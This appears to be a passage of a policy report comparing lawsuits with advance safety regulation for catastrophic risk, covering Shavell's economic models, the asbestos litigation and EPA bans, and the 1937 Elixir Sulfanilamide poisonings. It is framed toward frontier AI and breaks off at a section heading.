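# Litigation versus Advance Regulation for Catastrophic Risk: Drugs, Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

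## How lawsuits and safety rules control risk

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible after the event, usually for money. Advance regulation, also called ex ante regulation, sets safety requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as standards, licences and inspections. Nearly every country uses both, but the balance varies greatly between hazards. A householder may fell a tree without permission but can be sued if it lands on a neighbour's garage, whereas a company may not sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor without a public authority's approval. Legislators and scholars still disagree about which pattern to follow for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

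The choice between lawsuits and advance rules matters most for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm so large that those responsible could not pay for it, or that payment could not repair it. A successful lawsuit ends in a payment, so it cannot fully remedy such harm. Economists of law worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and their reasoning explains much of why drugs and reactors need permission in advance while felling a tree does not.

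### What a tort claim involves

A person who brings a tort claim must usually prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, as a driver does to other road users, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a loss a court can measure in money. In the United States, each side can compel the other to provide documents and testimony during discovery, a stage before trial. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which compensate for the loss. If the conduct was especially bad, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter.

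Under negligence, a plaintiff must prove a breach, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed much of the theory of how to choose between courts and regulators.

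Both strict liability and negligence can make a firm careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $1 million, and a valve costing $4,000 a year would halve that chance. The valve would save the neighbours $5,000 a year on average, so it is worth having, but an owner who never pays for their losses has no financial reason to fit it. Under strict liability, the owner bears the whole expected loss of $10,000 a year, and so spends $4,000 to save $5,000. Under negligence, a court weighing the same figures would find the owner careless for not fitting the valve, so the owner fits it to avoid liability altogether.

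A court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm, while one applying negligence must also determine what care was reasonable and what care the defendant took. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to consider scaling back the activity or stopping it. Shavell shows that the resulting excess of activity matters more when more harm remains despite everyone taking proper care. This is an argument for strict liability where even careful operation is dangerous.

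### Standards, licences and premarket approval

Some forms of advance regulation are stricter than others. A standard sets rules for how people carry on an activity, such as a speed limit or a temperature for pasteurising milk, but anyone may start without permission. Regulators enforce standards through inspections and fines. A licence gives permission to a particular operator or site, and the authority can attach conditions to it or revoke it. Under premarket approval, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence and approved the sale. If the regulator does nothing, a firm that needs approval must wait, while a firm under a standard can carry on. Premarket approval also shifts the burden of proof from the victim, who must show in court that the product did harm, to the applicant, who must show beforehand that it is acceptably safe.

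Regulators can use all of these tools before any harm has happened, and even when the firm has no money. For example, an inspector can close a bankrupt plant. But the tools depend on the regulator knowing what to require, which is where the economic comparison with lawsuits begins.

### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

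Liability usually has the advantage of leaving decisions about care to the people who know most about the risk. Someone cutting down a tree, for example, can judge better than any authority how likely it is to fall on a neighbour's garage. For large hazards, it is less clear who knows more. Some dangers, such as carrying explosives through tunnels, are common knowledge, so a regulator needs no special insight to forbid them. Others require medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise that a public body may assemble more easily than a firm. Shavell did not claim that private parties always lose their advantage in knowledge in regulated fields, and a company with an entirely new technology may understand it better than any official. Considering knowledge alone, the case for liability still holds for some catastrophic hazards, unless the regulator can require the company to share what it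 knows.

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it ignores any potential loss beyond that amount. This matters little when a tree hits a garage, but much more when a dam collapses or a hotel burns. Catastrophes, almost by definition, cause more harm than the firm responsible can pay for, which is a strong reason to control them through regulation.

An injurer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends as much on the type of disaster as on its size. It is clear who damaged the garage, and there is little doubt about who is responsible when a plant explodes. A lung cancer may come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither, and may appear decades after the exposure. Harm can also be spread so thinly over so many people that nobody thinks it worth suing. In the later survey, Shavell gives an example in which the victim would lose $100 but a suit would cost him $200, so he does not sue.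 If the injurer had expected a suit, he would have spent $1 on care and cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. A credible threat of suit would therefore have reduced the expected cost to society from $100 to $4, including legal costs.

Administrative cost is the strongest argument for relying on the courts. A regulator must check everyone, including people who would never have hurt anybody, while courts get involved only after harm occurs. If care prevented every accident, liability would cost nothing to run. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Administrative cost matters little for catastrophic risks, because only a few firms may be able to cause a catastrophe, and inspecting them costs little compared with the potential loss.

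Shavell concluded that the existing division between lawsuits and safety rules is broadly rational, because the features of typical torts suit liability and those of serious health and environmental hazards call for direct regulation. He claimed only a rough fit, since interest groups also influence what gets regulated.

### The model

The reasoning becomes exact in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the working paper of an article that appeared in 1984. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises but by less and less, and h the harm if the accident happens. Firms differ in h, and each knows its own. Society's aim is the smallest possible total of care and expected harm:

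x + p(x)h

The firm should therefore keep spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. This level of care, x\*(h), rises with h because more dangerous firms should take more care.

Now leave the firm to the courts. Let y be its assets and q the probability that someone sues it after an accident. A firm that cares only about its average costs will minimise something else:

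x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes as much care as a socially responsible firm would if the harm were only q·min(h, y). This is less than the ideal level unless suit is certain and the firm's assets cover the harm. Care rises with the potential harm only until h equals y, so a firm with $80,000 takes the same care whether it might do $80,000 of damage or $80 million. This undercuts the best argument for liability, which is that it lets care vary with each firm's circumstances. Among firms whose potential harm exceeds their assets, liability produces a uniform level of care, as a crude regulation would, and that level is too low for all of them.

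The regulator in the model, by contrast, can compel any level of care but cannot tell firms apart, so it must set one standard for all. The best uniform standard is the care that would be ideal for a firm posing the average harm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little. Licensing and premarket approval avoid this limitation, because an authority that examines each reactor or drug individually need not treat them all as average. The model does not account for such individual review, and to that extent it understates what these regimes can do.

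Given these two handicaps, Shavell concludes that regulation does better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when firms are so alike that a single standard fits nearly all of them. Liability does better when firms vary widely and their incentives are close to complete. If every firm is sure to be sued and can pay in full, liability alone achieves the ideal.

Between the extremes, the best policy uses both tools, with a lower standard than if regulation stood alone. The lower standard spares the safest firms some needless expense, while more dangerous firms still exceed it because they might have to pay damages. When liability creates only very weak incentives, it doesn't lead any firm to exceed the standard. The regulator must then set the standard at the same level as it would without courts, and liability adds nothing to safety. Liability may still compensate victims or bring facts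 to light, but the model includes neither function.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows about a component of risk that is common to all firms but unknown to them. If the true risk is well above what firms believe, the case for regulation is stronger, because their ignorance compounds their weak incentives to take care. If the true risk is well below what they believe, liability alone may already lead them to take more care than is warranted.

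### A worked example

Shavell illustrates the results with firms whose potential harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The accident probability is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so ideal spending is ten times the natural logarithm of 0.1h. It ranges from about $69 for the safest firm to about $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is $86.12. He then tries three combinations of assets and probability of suit.

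The table shows the average cost per firm, including both care and expected harm. The standards in the last column are Shavell's, but the averages were calculated for this report from his function. If every firm took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | $86.12 standard alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73, with a standard of $70 |
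| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04, with a standard of $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12, with a standard of $86.12 |

When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the $70 standard binds only those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and liability leads the rest to exceed it. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the standard rises to $76 and binds firms that could do less than about $31,000 of harm. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, it binds every firm, and liability adds nothing. Shavell reports that liability alone also does better than the uniform standard for firms with $70,000, but the recomputed averages put it five cents behind, so that case is best treated as a tie.

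Using liability and the standard together does at least as well as any other option in every row, but the gains are small. They are a fraction of a cent for firms with $80,000 in assets and eight cents over the next best option for firms with $70,000. Choosing the wrong single tool costs more. Relying on the standard where liability works well wastes $1.39 per firm, while relying on liability where it works badly wastes $3.32, and the latter loss grows as assets shrink relative to harm.

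With this accident function, the probability of an accident under liability is h/(q·min(h, y)) times the ideal probability. Take a firm with assets (y) of $100 billion whose product could cause a catastrophe with $1 trillion of harm (h). If suit is certain (q = 1), the factor is ten, meaning the firm takes so little care that an accident is ten times as likely as it should be. If there is only an even chance of suit, the factor is twenty. These multiples are calculated from Shavell's function and are not his own figures. They depend on the function's shape, in which every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If risk fell only in inverse proportion to spending, the multiple with certain suit would be about three. Whatever the shape, an accident is more likely than it should be, and a further tenfold increase in the harm would not lead the firm to spend more on care.

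### Firms that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court may award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) isolated the effects of this by assuming that an injurer would certainly be sued. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, it takes too little care and also enters activities it should have stayed out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because its own exposure stops at $100 million.

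A negligence rule reduces this problem because taking due care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Escaping liability is a large reward even for a firm that could not have paid in full, so a firm somewhat poorer than the harm it might cause may still take the ideal level of care. How much poorer it can be depends on the numbers. With the accident function of the worked example, a firm takes full care under negligence as long as q·min(h, y) is at least about 37% of the harm (again calculated here, not taken from Shavell). For the company with $100 billion facing a $1 trillion harm, the figure is 10%, so it would rather be negligent.

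Judgment-proof firms have little wish to buy liability insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. The state can make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear operators up to a limit. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he faces an expected liability of $1,000 for an expected harm of $10,000. If he must carry $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000 and so bears a much larger share of the risk he creates.

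Whether he also becomes more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe his precautions. If it can, it will charge him less for taking them, and reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 in premiums, compared with the $100 that reduction is worth to him without insurance. If it can't, it will charge the same whatever he does, and the policy removes even his modest fear of losing his own assets. The 1986 paper gives the example of a utility whose insurer can check whether a safety device is installed, but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its reactor operators. Compulsory insurance could therefore make firms less careful about a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

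Other remedies have their own drawbacks. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out the poorest operators, including some whose activity was worth its risk. Holding parent companies or lenders liable adds defendants with more money, which helps if they can control what the firm does. Prison frightens managers who have no money to lose, but it is costly to impose. Some writers on AI propose punitive damages for near misses, which a firm would pay while it is still solvent. Direct safety regulation deals with the lack of care in what Shavell calls "an immediate way", but it does not reduce excess activity, because a firm that complies still does not pay for the harm that remains. For example, a reactor operator who meets every safety requirement and is exempt from liability may still build too many reactors.

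### Why regulators and courts can complement each other

Shavell argued for using both lawsuits and safety rules because some firms escape suit or cannot pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a separate reason that applies even to a rich firm that is sure to be sued. Courts decide what counts as negligence case by case, after the accident, so the firm has to guess beforehand how much care they will demand.

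Their model, set out at length in a working paper of the same title by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that uncertainty about the court's standard of care has two opposite effects. Extra care improves a firm's chance of meeting the standard, which encourages it to take more care than is ideal. But a firm that takes less care than is ideal may still escape liability if the court sets a lower standard, so it does not bear the full cost of the harm it risks. Firms take too much care when the uncertainty is small, because the first effect prevails, and too little when it is large, because the second does. They are also more likely to take too little if additional care is expensive or they expect courts to be lenient. The paper's examples are car accidents, where plentiful precedent leaves little uncertainty, and genetic engineering, then new, where there was a great deal.

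A minimum safety standard leads a firm that is unsure how much care courts will demand to raise its estimate, because it knows that no court will accept less than the regulation requires. The firm therefore takes more care, which is an improvement if uncertainty had led it to take too little, but makes matters worse if it was already overcautious. Where a standard does help, it should be set below the ideal level of care, because the remaining fear of liability will lead the firm to go beyond the standard and reach the ideal. If the standard were set at the ideal level, the same fear would lead the firm to take too much care.

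This gives a different argument for the arrangement Shavell recommended, and a reason to expect it to suit young technologies in particular. The argument has limits. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume firms can always pay and regulators make no mistakes. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz 1998), a short comment on the article, showed that the proofs also need a further assumption. It supplies one that it calls mild, which is that damages equal the harm expected in advance and that the accident probability does not depend on the same facts that determine the court's view. Where a suit has no chance of succeeding, Kolstad and colleagues recommend regulation alone, set at the ideal level, instead of joint use. One possible example they give is a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but "suspected of being catastrophic".

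The law in many countries treats safety regulation as a minimum standard. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, point out that in most American courts an unexcused breach of a safety rule counts as negligence in itself, while compliance is no complete defence. Their explanation builds on the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause. Such a firm may profit from a gross violation, which saves a great deal on care, but not from a slight one, which saves little and still exposes it to liability. A regulation that rules out only gross violations can therefore be enough to make the firm take proper care. Tort law deters the minor violations, so the regulator need not know exactly how much care is ideal.

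That result is reassuring for ordinary hazards, but less so as the harm grows relative to the firm's assets. For the $100 billion firm and the $1 trillion harm, again using the accident function from Shavell's example and assuming that a suit is certain, a minimum standard would have to bring the accident probability to within about 12% of the ideal before the firm would choose due care over violating it (this figure is also arithmetic, not a result from the paper). To set a standard that close to the ideal, a regulator would need nearly all the knowledge that the soft standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

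### What the theory leaves out

Shavell's model treats every harm as a sum of money, so a solvent defendant can fully compensate for it. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* deals with cases in which compensation is only partial, because the victim has died or suffered serious injury, and in which potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. Negligence liability alone is then inefficient, even if the defendant has unlimited assets, and the best policy may combine it with regulation. Judges also refine their view of reasonable care from one accident to the next, which they cannot do when the harm is irreversible and can happen only once.

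The formula also leaves out time. When illness appears thirty years after exposure, the managers who chose the level of care have retired and the firm may have dissolved. One can treat this as a lower q and a lower y, which weakens liability further. Delay is also a drawback of regulation, and omitting it makes regulation look better than it is. The basic model includes no benefit from the activity itself, so a rule that keeps a useful medicine off the market for five years does no harm in the model. Anyone who applies the model to premarket approval has to add that lost benefit.

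For the argument about catastrophes, the model's largest omission is that regulators can misjudge the harm. Shavell's regulator cannot tell individual firms apart, but it knows the average harm and precisely how care reduces risk. Suppose it underestimates the harm by a factor of ten and sets its standard accordingly. With the example's accident function, an accident becomes ten times as likely as it should be, the same increase as when a firm can pay only a tenth of the damage. The case for advance regulation therefore depends on whether officials are likely to misjudge the danger by as large a factor as the harm exceeds the firm's means, which cannot be determined from the formula.

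An agency captured by the industry it oversees will consistently err in the industry's favor. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci mention work by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort arguing that dividing regulatory power among several agencies reduces the danger of capture. Courts can also reduce it, because the industry would have to win them over separately. But courts are vulnerable too, since a firm facing a single judgment that would destroy it has more reason to bribe or intimidate than one facing a routine inspection.

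## Asbestos: a hazard left largely to the courts

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into pipe insulation, cement, brake linings and protective clothing. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a chronic and sometimes fatal lung disease, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. American companies sold it for decades without needing a regulator's approval. Victims began to win in court in the 1970s, starting what became the longest-running mass litigation in US history. That litigation is the fullest record of how liability works when harm is slow and widespread, but it is an imperfect test because the law kept many victims out of court for much of the period.

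### Early knowledge and heavy use

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, summarized the history of the medical evidence. In 1924 a researcher in England described asbestosis in someone who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos textiles. The first American compensation claim followed in 1927, and British investigators examined textile factories in 1928 and 1929. By the mid-1930s the medical profession accepted the hazard, and doctors had reported cases among both insulation and factory workers. In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the danger in textile factories and urged eliminating hazardous exposures.

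A large 1945 survey of insulation workers in eastern Navy shipyards came too early to show the risk of asbestosis. The researchers found only three cases and called the work relatively safe, but 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. A regulator relying on the survey would have underestimated the danger, just as an employer would have.

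Heavy use of asbestos continued into the early 1970s. RAND, an American research organisation that has studied the litigation since the early 1980s, cites an estimate that 27.5 million workers were at risk. The lowest projection of the resulting cancers for 1985 to 2009, about 40,000, came from a study under contract with the manufacturer Johns-Manville, and the highest, about 229,000, came from one for the Department of Labor. RAND checked the highest projection against national cancer data, for mesothelioma only, and found it between 20% too high and 10% too low, depending on the year. Estimates of the harm therefore differed more than fivefold even in the 1980s, when most of the exposure had already happened.

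### *Borel* and the claims that followed

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust from his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor saw cloudy patches on his X-rays and advised him to avoid asbestos as much as he could. Surgeons removed his right lung in 1970, and he died before his case came to trial.

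Borel had sued several manufacturers of the materials he handled, arguing that they should have warned him. A jury found them strictly liable, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in September 1973. This strict liability was qualified, since a manufacturer had to warn only of dangers that an expert could reasonably have foreseen. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a law reporter's summary of the case, the companies had neither tested their products nor used research that had been public for over thirty years. They would have been liable even if the danger had been discovered only recently, because the disease is cumulative and the latest exposure could have added to it.

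Borel had worked at many sites with many companies' products, and nobody could determine whose dust had made him ill. The court held the defendants jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim can collect the whole award from any one of them.

Few lawyers took asbestos cases at first. Each case required scientific evidence that asbestos causes disease and an investigation linking the plaintiff's illness to particular products, and the defendants were large companies that fought hard. By the mid-1980s, according to RAND, law firms in shipyard and petrochemical districts had found a cheaper method. They organised mass screenings of workers, filed hundreds of claims together and negotiated them as a group. Defendants often paid for weak claims to settle strong ones, and some reportedly paid a few hundred dollars on virtually every claim without much attention to its facts. In 1985 ten firms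 handled a quarter of the annual filings against major defendants, and a decade later ten firms handled three-quarters.

Major defendants that had received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s were receiving three to five times as many by 2000. More than 90% of the new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and some evidence suggests that most of these claimants could still live normally. They still had reason to file, because scarring of the lung lining counts as an injury in many states and starts the time limit for suing. Some courts responded by creating inactive lists, on which claimants could register a case and wait until the disease progressed. Lawyers also tried to settle all future claims against about twenty companies at once, but the Supreme Court rejected that settlement in 1997 and a similar one in 1999.

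### Bankruptcy and the trusts

The lead defendant, Johns-Manville (by then the Manville Corporation), filed for bankruptcy in 1982 under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which halts lawsuits while a company reorganises. The reorganisation created a trust to pay asbestos victims, which the company funded and which took over its present and future asbestos claims. Congress later amended the code to make such trusts easier to set up.

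A trust can reserve money for people who are not yet ill, which an ordinary lawsuit cannot do. But 75% of current claimants must support the plan that sets its terms, so the law firms with the most clients have the most power in the negotiations. Most of those clients do not have cancer. RAND notes that many trusts pay only a small fraction of the agreed value of a claim.

At least 73 companies facing substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, about half of them since 2000. This count somewhat overstates how many were unable to pay, because solvent companies also used Chapter 11 to cap their liability. Because the filings protected the main manufacturers from suit, lawyers demanded more money from companies on the edge of the litigation and looked for new ones to sue. The first wave of suits had involved about 300 companies, according to EHS Today's *Cost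 of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*, and by the end of 2002 plaintiffs had named at least 8,400.

Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, summarised the findings of RAND's main study. About 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. This is how the money divided:

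| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other expenses | $19 billion | 27% |
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

On these shares, the system spent about $1.38 to deliver each dollar that reached a claimant, which fits the estimates Shavell cites for lawsuits in general. The claimants' share was 37% in RAND's 1983 study, so the process had become only slightly more efficient after two decades of experience with mass settlement. The $30 billion averages about $41,000 per person who had filed, but this figure covers both fatal cancers and scarring without symptoms.

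Whether the sickest claimants received enough is less certain. *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that RAND's interim study had found that the most seriously ill were inadequately compensated. The final study was more cautious because nobody had published a comparison of what claimants received with what they had lost. Later changes favoured the sickest. An issue brief from the American Academy of Actuaries (2006) describes revised payment rules at the Manville trust, state laws that set medical criteria for bringing a claim, and a fall in filings for less severe conditions in 2004 and 2005.

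### Why the threat of suit came too late

Asbestos disease typically appears 20 to 40 years after a worker's first exposure. Suppose a company in 1945 foresaw that its dust would do $100,000 of harm to a worker 35 years later. At 5% interest, it could cover that sum by setting aside about $18,000. If the worker had only an even chance of suing and winning, the expected cost would fall to $9,000. If the company also expected its assets to cover only a fifth of what it would owe by then, the expected cost would fall to $1,800. The figures are invented, but they show how the handicaps of delay, uncertain recovery and insolvency multiply.

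The second and third reductions are failures of deterrence, but the first is not necessarily one, since governments also give less weight to harm far in the future. Protective equipment costing $5,000 would be worth buying to avoid harm with a present value of $18,000, yet the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

The delay also allowed harm to accumulate. A company could keep exposing new workers to asbestos for decades before the first verdict, and by then it owed compensation for all of those years. When a plant explodes, by contrast, its owner and every similar owner learn at once what carelessness costs. Although no single asbestos exposure was catastrophic, the total harm was, and it left the manufacturers of an ordinary product judgment-proof.

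Joint and several liability helped victims who could not identify the source of their disease, but it weakened the link between a company's conduct and what it paid. A careful company could have to pay a bankrupt one's share. As Carroll and colleagues point out, business leaders who think verdicts have little to do with their own behaviour have no reason to change it. This criticism applies mostly to cases against the later, peripheral defendants. RAND considers it indisputable that the manufacturers who were the main targets through the 1980s were responsible for widespread exposure.

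### Whether the courts were open at all

A rival explanation for the failure of deterrence is that much of tort law did not apply for decades. Under workers' compensation, employers pay limited benefits to injured workers regardless of fault, and in return the workers generally cannot sue them. An asbestos factory worker who fell ill in 1935 could therefore claim benefits but normally could not have a jury judge the company's conduct. It was only in the years after *Borel* that lawyers in several states persuaded courts to let asbestos manufacturers' own employees sue for damages.

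This explanation is strongest for the 1930s. Factory workers were already ill by then and doctors knew why, so latency was no obstacle to the first suits. Large verdicts in 1935 might have changed how manufacturers treated their workers before the wartime shipyards expanded. The total harm would also have been smaller then, and the companies more likely to be able to pay for it. The delay in suing them thus contributed to their later insolvency.

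The bar on suing employers explains less about people like Borel, because he sued manufacturers he did not work for, and workers' compensation did not protect them. However, the rule of strict liability he relied on was recent. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of US law, had adopted it only in 1965. Open courts would not have removed the delay for insulators either, because few of those who started work in 1940 could have been diagnosed before the 1950s. Asbestos therefore does not prove that liability fails wherever it is given a fair chance. The long delay between exposure and disease would have weakened deterrence in any case, and the bar on suing employers removed much of what remained.

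### Regulation was late as well

Advance regulation did no better for most of this period. The Public Health Service could recommend precautions in 1938, but Congress did not authorise the Secretary of Labor to set mandatory national limits on toxic exposures at work until the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (Brodeur, 1973, *Casualties Of The Workplace*). Trade unionists objected that the resulting asbestos limit was too weak. Federal agencies then banned particular uses one at a time. The Maryland Department of the Environment dates the ban on installing moulded asbestos pipe and boiler insulation to 1975, and EPA's *U.S. Federal Bans on Asbestos* lists bans on wall-patching compounds and artificial fireplace embers in 1977 and on further sprayed coatings in 1978.

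The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on a general ban in 1979, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. It reviewed over a hundred studies and in 1989 issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The estimates of lives saved are small compared with the projected cancer deaths, partly because the EPA counted benefits over only thirteen years and partly because much of the exposure had already happened.

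The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA could use the Act against it. But the Act required the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk adequately, and the agency had compared only a total ban with no further action, without calculating what labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. It had also declined to assess the risks of substitutes, some of them known carcinogens. The court calculated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

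Latency made the regulator's case harder too. The court said that the EPA should discount lives saved from the date of injury, not the date of exposure, which reduces the calculated benefit of preventing a cancer that appears thirty years later. It also criticised the thirteen-year period, noting that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculations ended. A longer period would have captured more of the benefits and so strengthened the agency's case.

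The Act placed the burden of proof on the EPA, even for a product that had been killing people for decades. Under premarket approval, the manufacturer would have carried that burden. The EPA's 1991 defeat is therefore evidence against a weak form of regulation, but it provides little evidence about licensing. The defeat had effects well beyond asbestos, and Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered "a dead letter". The ban survived only for products that were no longer on the US market when the EPA issued the rule.

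Congress amended the Act in 2016 and removed the least-burdensome requirement. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. The ban covers products such as gaskets, vehicle brakes and the diaphragms that chemical plants use to make chlorine, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years. The agency considered revising the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July. Industry groups challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too lenient.

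In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule for lack of standing, the requirement to show a concrete injury before suing. The court did not decide whether the rule was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, but that it does not cover asbestos already in place. Firefighters had cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court did not accept their increased risk as an injury. Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, compares this with his own field, where workers can also claim only for disease, not for the risk of it.

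The rule stands for now, but its legal basis is uncertain. In September 2026, another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests this decision could disrupt the EPA's approach as much as the 1991 ruling did.

### What the suits brought to light

In *Borel*, the evidence about what manufacturers should have known came largely from published medical research. In other early cases, plaintiffs' lawyers introduced evidence that several major manufacturers had actually known of the dangers as early as the 1930s and had concealed them from their employees. According to RAND, when the companies replied that knowledge of the danger to factory workers was irrelevant to insulators, the lawyers looked for proof that the companies had known of the danger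 to insulators too.

Medical journals can show that a manufacturer ought to have known of a danger, which is enough for failure to warn, but internal company records like these can show that it did know and chose to keep quiet, which can justify punitive damages. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have a strong reason to look for such records and can demand them through discovery. The Public Health Service had published its warning in 1938, but only private lawsuits publicly established what the companies themselves had known. The early, individually contested cases probably contributed more to this than the later mass settlements, in which some defendants paid without examining the facts of each claim.

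The suits may also have hastened the end of asbestos use. After *Borel*, a manufacturer that kept selling insulation without proper warnings could expect to pay for the resulting disease. American production and use have declined since 1976, well before the EPA's general ban in 1989. The workplace limits and the first partial bans date from the same few years as the start of the decline, so it cannot be credited to the courts alone. Workers who had breathed the dust between 1940 and the 1970s could get only compensation from lawsuits. RAND cites a projection of about 89,000 new US mesothelioma cases between 2005 and 2049.

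## The 1937 elixir and thalidomide: why new drugs need approval before sale

In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people within weeks, which led the United States to control medicines before sale. The manufacturer's name was on the label, and the victims' families sued promptly and collected damages. The case is a fairer test of lawsuits than asbestos because almost nothing stood in the plaintiffs' way. Asbestos manufacturers escaped lawsuits for decades, partly because the disease took so long to appear.

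### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had used sulfanilamide safely for some time, as tablets and powder, to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), published in a magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, describes what followed. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze, which made up 72% of the product (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

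The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were in severe pain for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed, and doctors knew of no antidote.

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests or forbid the sale of a dangerous drug. The FDA could seize the 1937 elixir only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency charged the company with misbranding. If the label had said "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover the drug.

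Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they went through 20,000 sales slips in one establishment. By Ballentine's account, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six gallons caused all the deaths. The Scientist estimates that the recovery saved as many as 4,000 lives, which is roughly how many people would have died if the recovered elixir had killed at the same rate per gallon.

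Fear of blame hampered the recall. Massengill's first telegrams asked for the product back without mentioning that it could kill, and the company sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that none had died, when four had. Ballentine suggests that such doctors may have feared being held accountable. Liability can thus give people a reason to hide what they know after an accident, when that information is most urgently needed.

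### What the families recovered

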